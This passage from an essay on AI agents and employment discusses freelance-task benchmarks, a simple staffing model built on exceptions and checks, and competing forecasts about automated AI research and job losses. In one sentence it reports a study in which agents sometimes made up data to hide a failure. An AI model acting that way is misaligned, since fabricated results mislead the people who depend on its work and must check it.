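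Freelance projects give almost the opposite picture. The Remote Labor Index covers 240 projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, that freelancers had completed for a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's to decide whether a paying client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an acceptance rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index appeared. A person would still have had to do, or at least repair, the other 84% of the projects.

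The tests differ in what counts as a success. Signal65's jobs end in an answer that a program can check, while the freelance test includes work such as animation, where clients have preferences that nobody wrote down. A job that consists mostly of work a program can check could lose nearly all its tasks to AI agents while the freelance score is still low.

Employers would care most about how AI models compare with an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. One employer with demanding research tasks does not represent the whole economy, but few tests have used current models on an organisation's real work.

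Even when agents produce good results, people can have a lot of checking to do. In a 2025 study, Wang, Shao and colleagues had 48 freelancers and four kinds of agent do the same 16 tasks. The agents worked at least 88% faster and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to hide a failure. Freelancers who used AI to help with their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who handed the work over to AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the output. Newer agents need fewer corrections, but someone still has to find out which results need correcting.

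### How staffing could change over time

A forecast needs to say how all this changes from year to year, and a simple model can show which assumptions matter. Measure everything against the human hours that the work took before automation. In each period:

staff = volume × (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *k*)

Here *e* is the share of working hours that went to exceptions before automation, and *k* is the effort people still spend on ordinary cases, mostly on checks, as a share of the effort those cases used to take.

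Suppose exceptions hold 80% of the old hours at first and the share halves every period. Checks stay at 15% of the old effort, and volume grows by 20% a period. At the start, staff is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83 of the original number. One period later, exceptions hold 40%, and staff is 1.2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.59. The table continues this path and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumptions | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
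|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Exceptions hold 40% at the start, not 80% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Checks take 5% of the old effort | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Volume stays the same | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Exceptions shrink by a quarter each period, not by half | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

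Exceptions delay the fall in staffing. If their starting share is halved, staff is at first 0.49 instead of 0.83, but after five periods it is 0.40 instead of 0.43. By then, checks make up about 85% of the remaining work in the original example. Lighter checks or constant volume would leave fewer than half as many people.

Staffing then starts to grow again because volume is rising while each check takes the same effort. This growth would not last if software also did the checking. With no checks, exceptions would occupy 6% of the original staff after five periods.

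The last row is the best case for the view that exceptions keep people in work. If the share of exceptions shrinks by only a quarter each period, growing volume nearly makes up for it, and three-quarters of the staff remain. With 20% growth, exceptions alone would keep the number of staff from falling only if their share shrank by no more than a sixth per period. A forecast that exceptions will protect jobs for long therefore depends on how fast agents learn to handle them and how fast demand grows.

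Existing tests allow a rough guess at how long agents might take to halve their failures. At OpenAI, failures on tasks of two to four hours fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, and at that pace they would halve in about 14 months. The same calculation gives about 17 months for tasks of four to eight hours. On the freelance projects, failures fell from 97.5% to about 84% in eight months, so halving would take about three years. METR's time horizon would grow about 15-fold in 14 months at its present pace, so a forecaster who treats that growth as a measure of how fast exceptions are declining would predict job losses much too early.

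These halving times could be too long, since a failure rate near 100% falls slowly at first and often faster later. They could also be too short for a refund department, where agents already handle the easy cases and the remaining failures may be harder to eliminate. The model also leaves out upkeep and duties that are never automated, and including them would raise every number in the table.

### What published forecasts assume

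The fastest forecast is for AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. A company would choose this only if it expected no exceptions that needed a person, or expected the AI's speed to outweigh any such exceptions.

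The forecast relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% six months earlier. If research speeds up this much, models will also learn other industries' exceptions faster, and each period in the staffing model will be shorter.

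METR's November tests also showed where people are still needed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, so models may take longer to learn work in which success is hard to define. Handling unusual cases is often this kind of work, because there is no agreed answer to check.

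OpenAI expects something similar to Lifland and colleagues but leaves more work for people. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision. For now, OpenAI's people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. These decisions are exceptions because the AI lacks permission to make them, as with refunds above the shop's limit, and OpenAI could reserve them for people however capable the AI became. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs goes further, since it depends on exceptions running out in ordinary offices and on employers no longer wanting people for whatever work remains.

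Tawil, who puts Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the "alarmed", illustrates their argument with the self-checkout kiosk. If one employee oversees four kiosks that replaced four cashiers, the exceptions still exist, but three of the four jobs are gone. In the staffing model, this workflow's exceptions and checks take a quarter of the old hours, and its volume does not grow.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the leading sceptics in Tawil's account. They expect AI to displace and assist workers gradually, over several decades or longer, while workers move towards supervising AI. They argue that agents are too brittle, cannot learn well on the job and run into edge cases, and that organisations take time to change. In the staffing model, their forecast means that exceptions decline slowly and checking still takes a lot of work. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review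 that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan expect AI to create more work than it removes. Their forecast depends on strong growth in demand, and exceptions matter to it mainly because they would mean that growth still requires people. If agents handled nearly everything, the forecast would have to rely on new kinds of jobs. Autor, whose view Tawil places near theirs, thinks large-scale job creation is possible but not the likely default.

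The forecasts disagree on measurable things, so each has observations that should change its supporters' minds:

| Forecast | What it assumes about exceptions | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: AI replaces AI researchers in 2027 | Soon too few to justify keeping people | AI-designed evaluations and research plans stay useless to experts through 2027 |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs could go by 2030 | Each new model absorbs most of them | The share of cases that agents hand over stays flat for two years in firms that keep updating them |
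| OpenAI: automated researcher by March 2028 | People keep the decisions reserved for them | Failure rates on the same research tasks stop falling, or OpenAI gives agents the reserved decisions |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: several decades | They shrink slowly, and people keep checking | Ordinary firms halve the hours spent on exceptions every year and cut checks without more errors |
| Andreessen and Tan: more jobs in the end | Growth outruns their decline | Work gets much cheaper, but volume and new jobs barely grow, as in translation |

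Some evidence would do little to show which of these forecasts is right. A further rise in METR's horizon fits nearly all of them, because even the sceptics accept that benchmark scores will improve. Weaker hiring of beginners fits both Amodei's forecast and a slow one in which firms stop recruiting while experienced staff handle the cases that agents pass on. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it much harder to explain a large firm that dismissed its experienced exception handlers, kept its volume of work and had no rise in complaints for a year.
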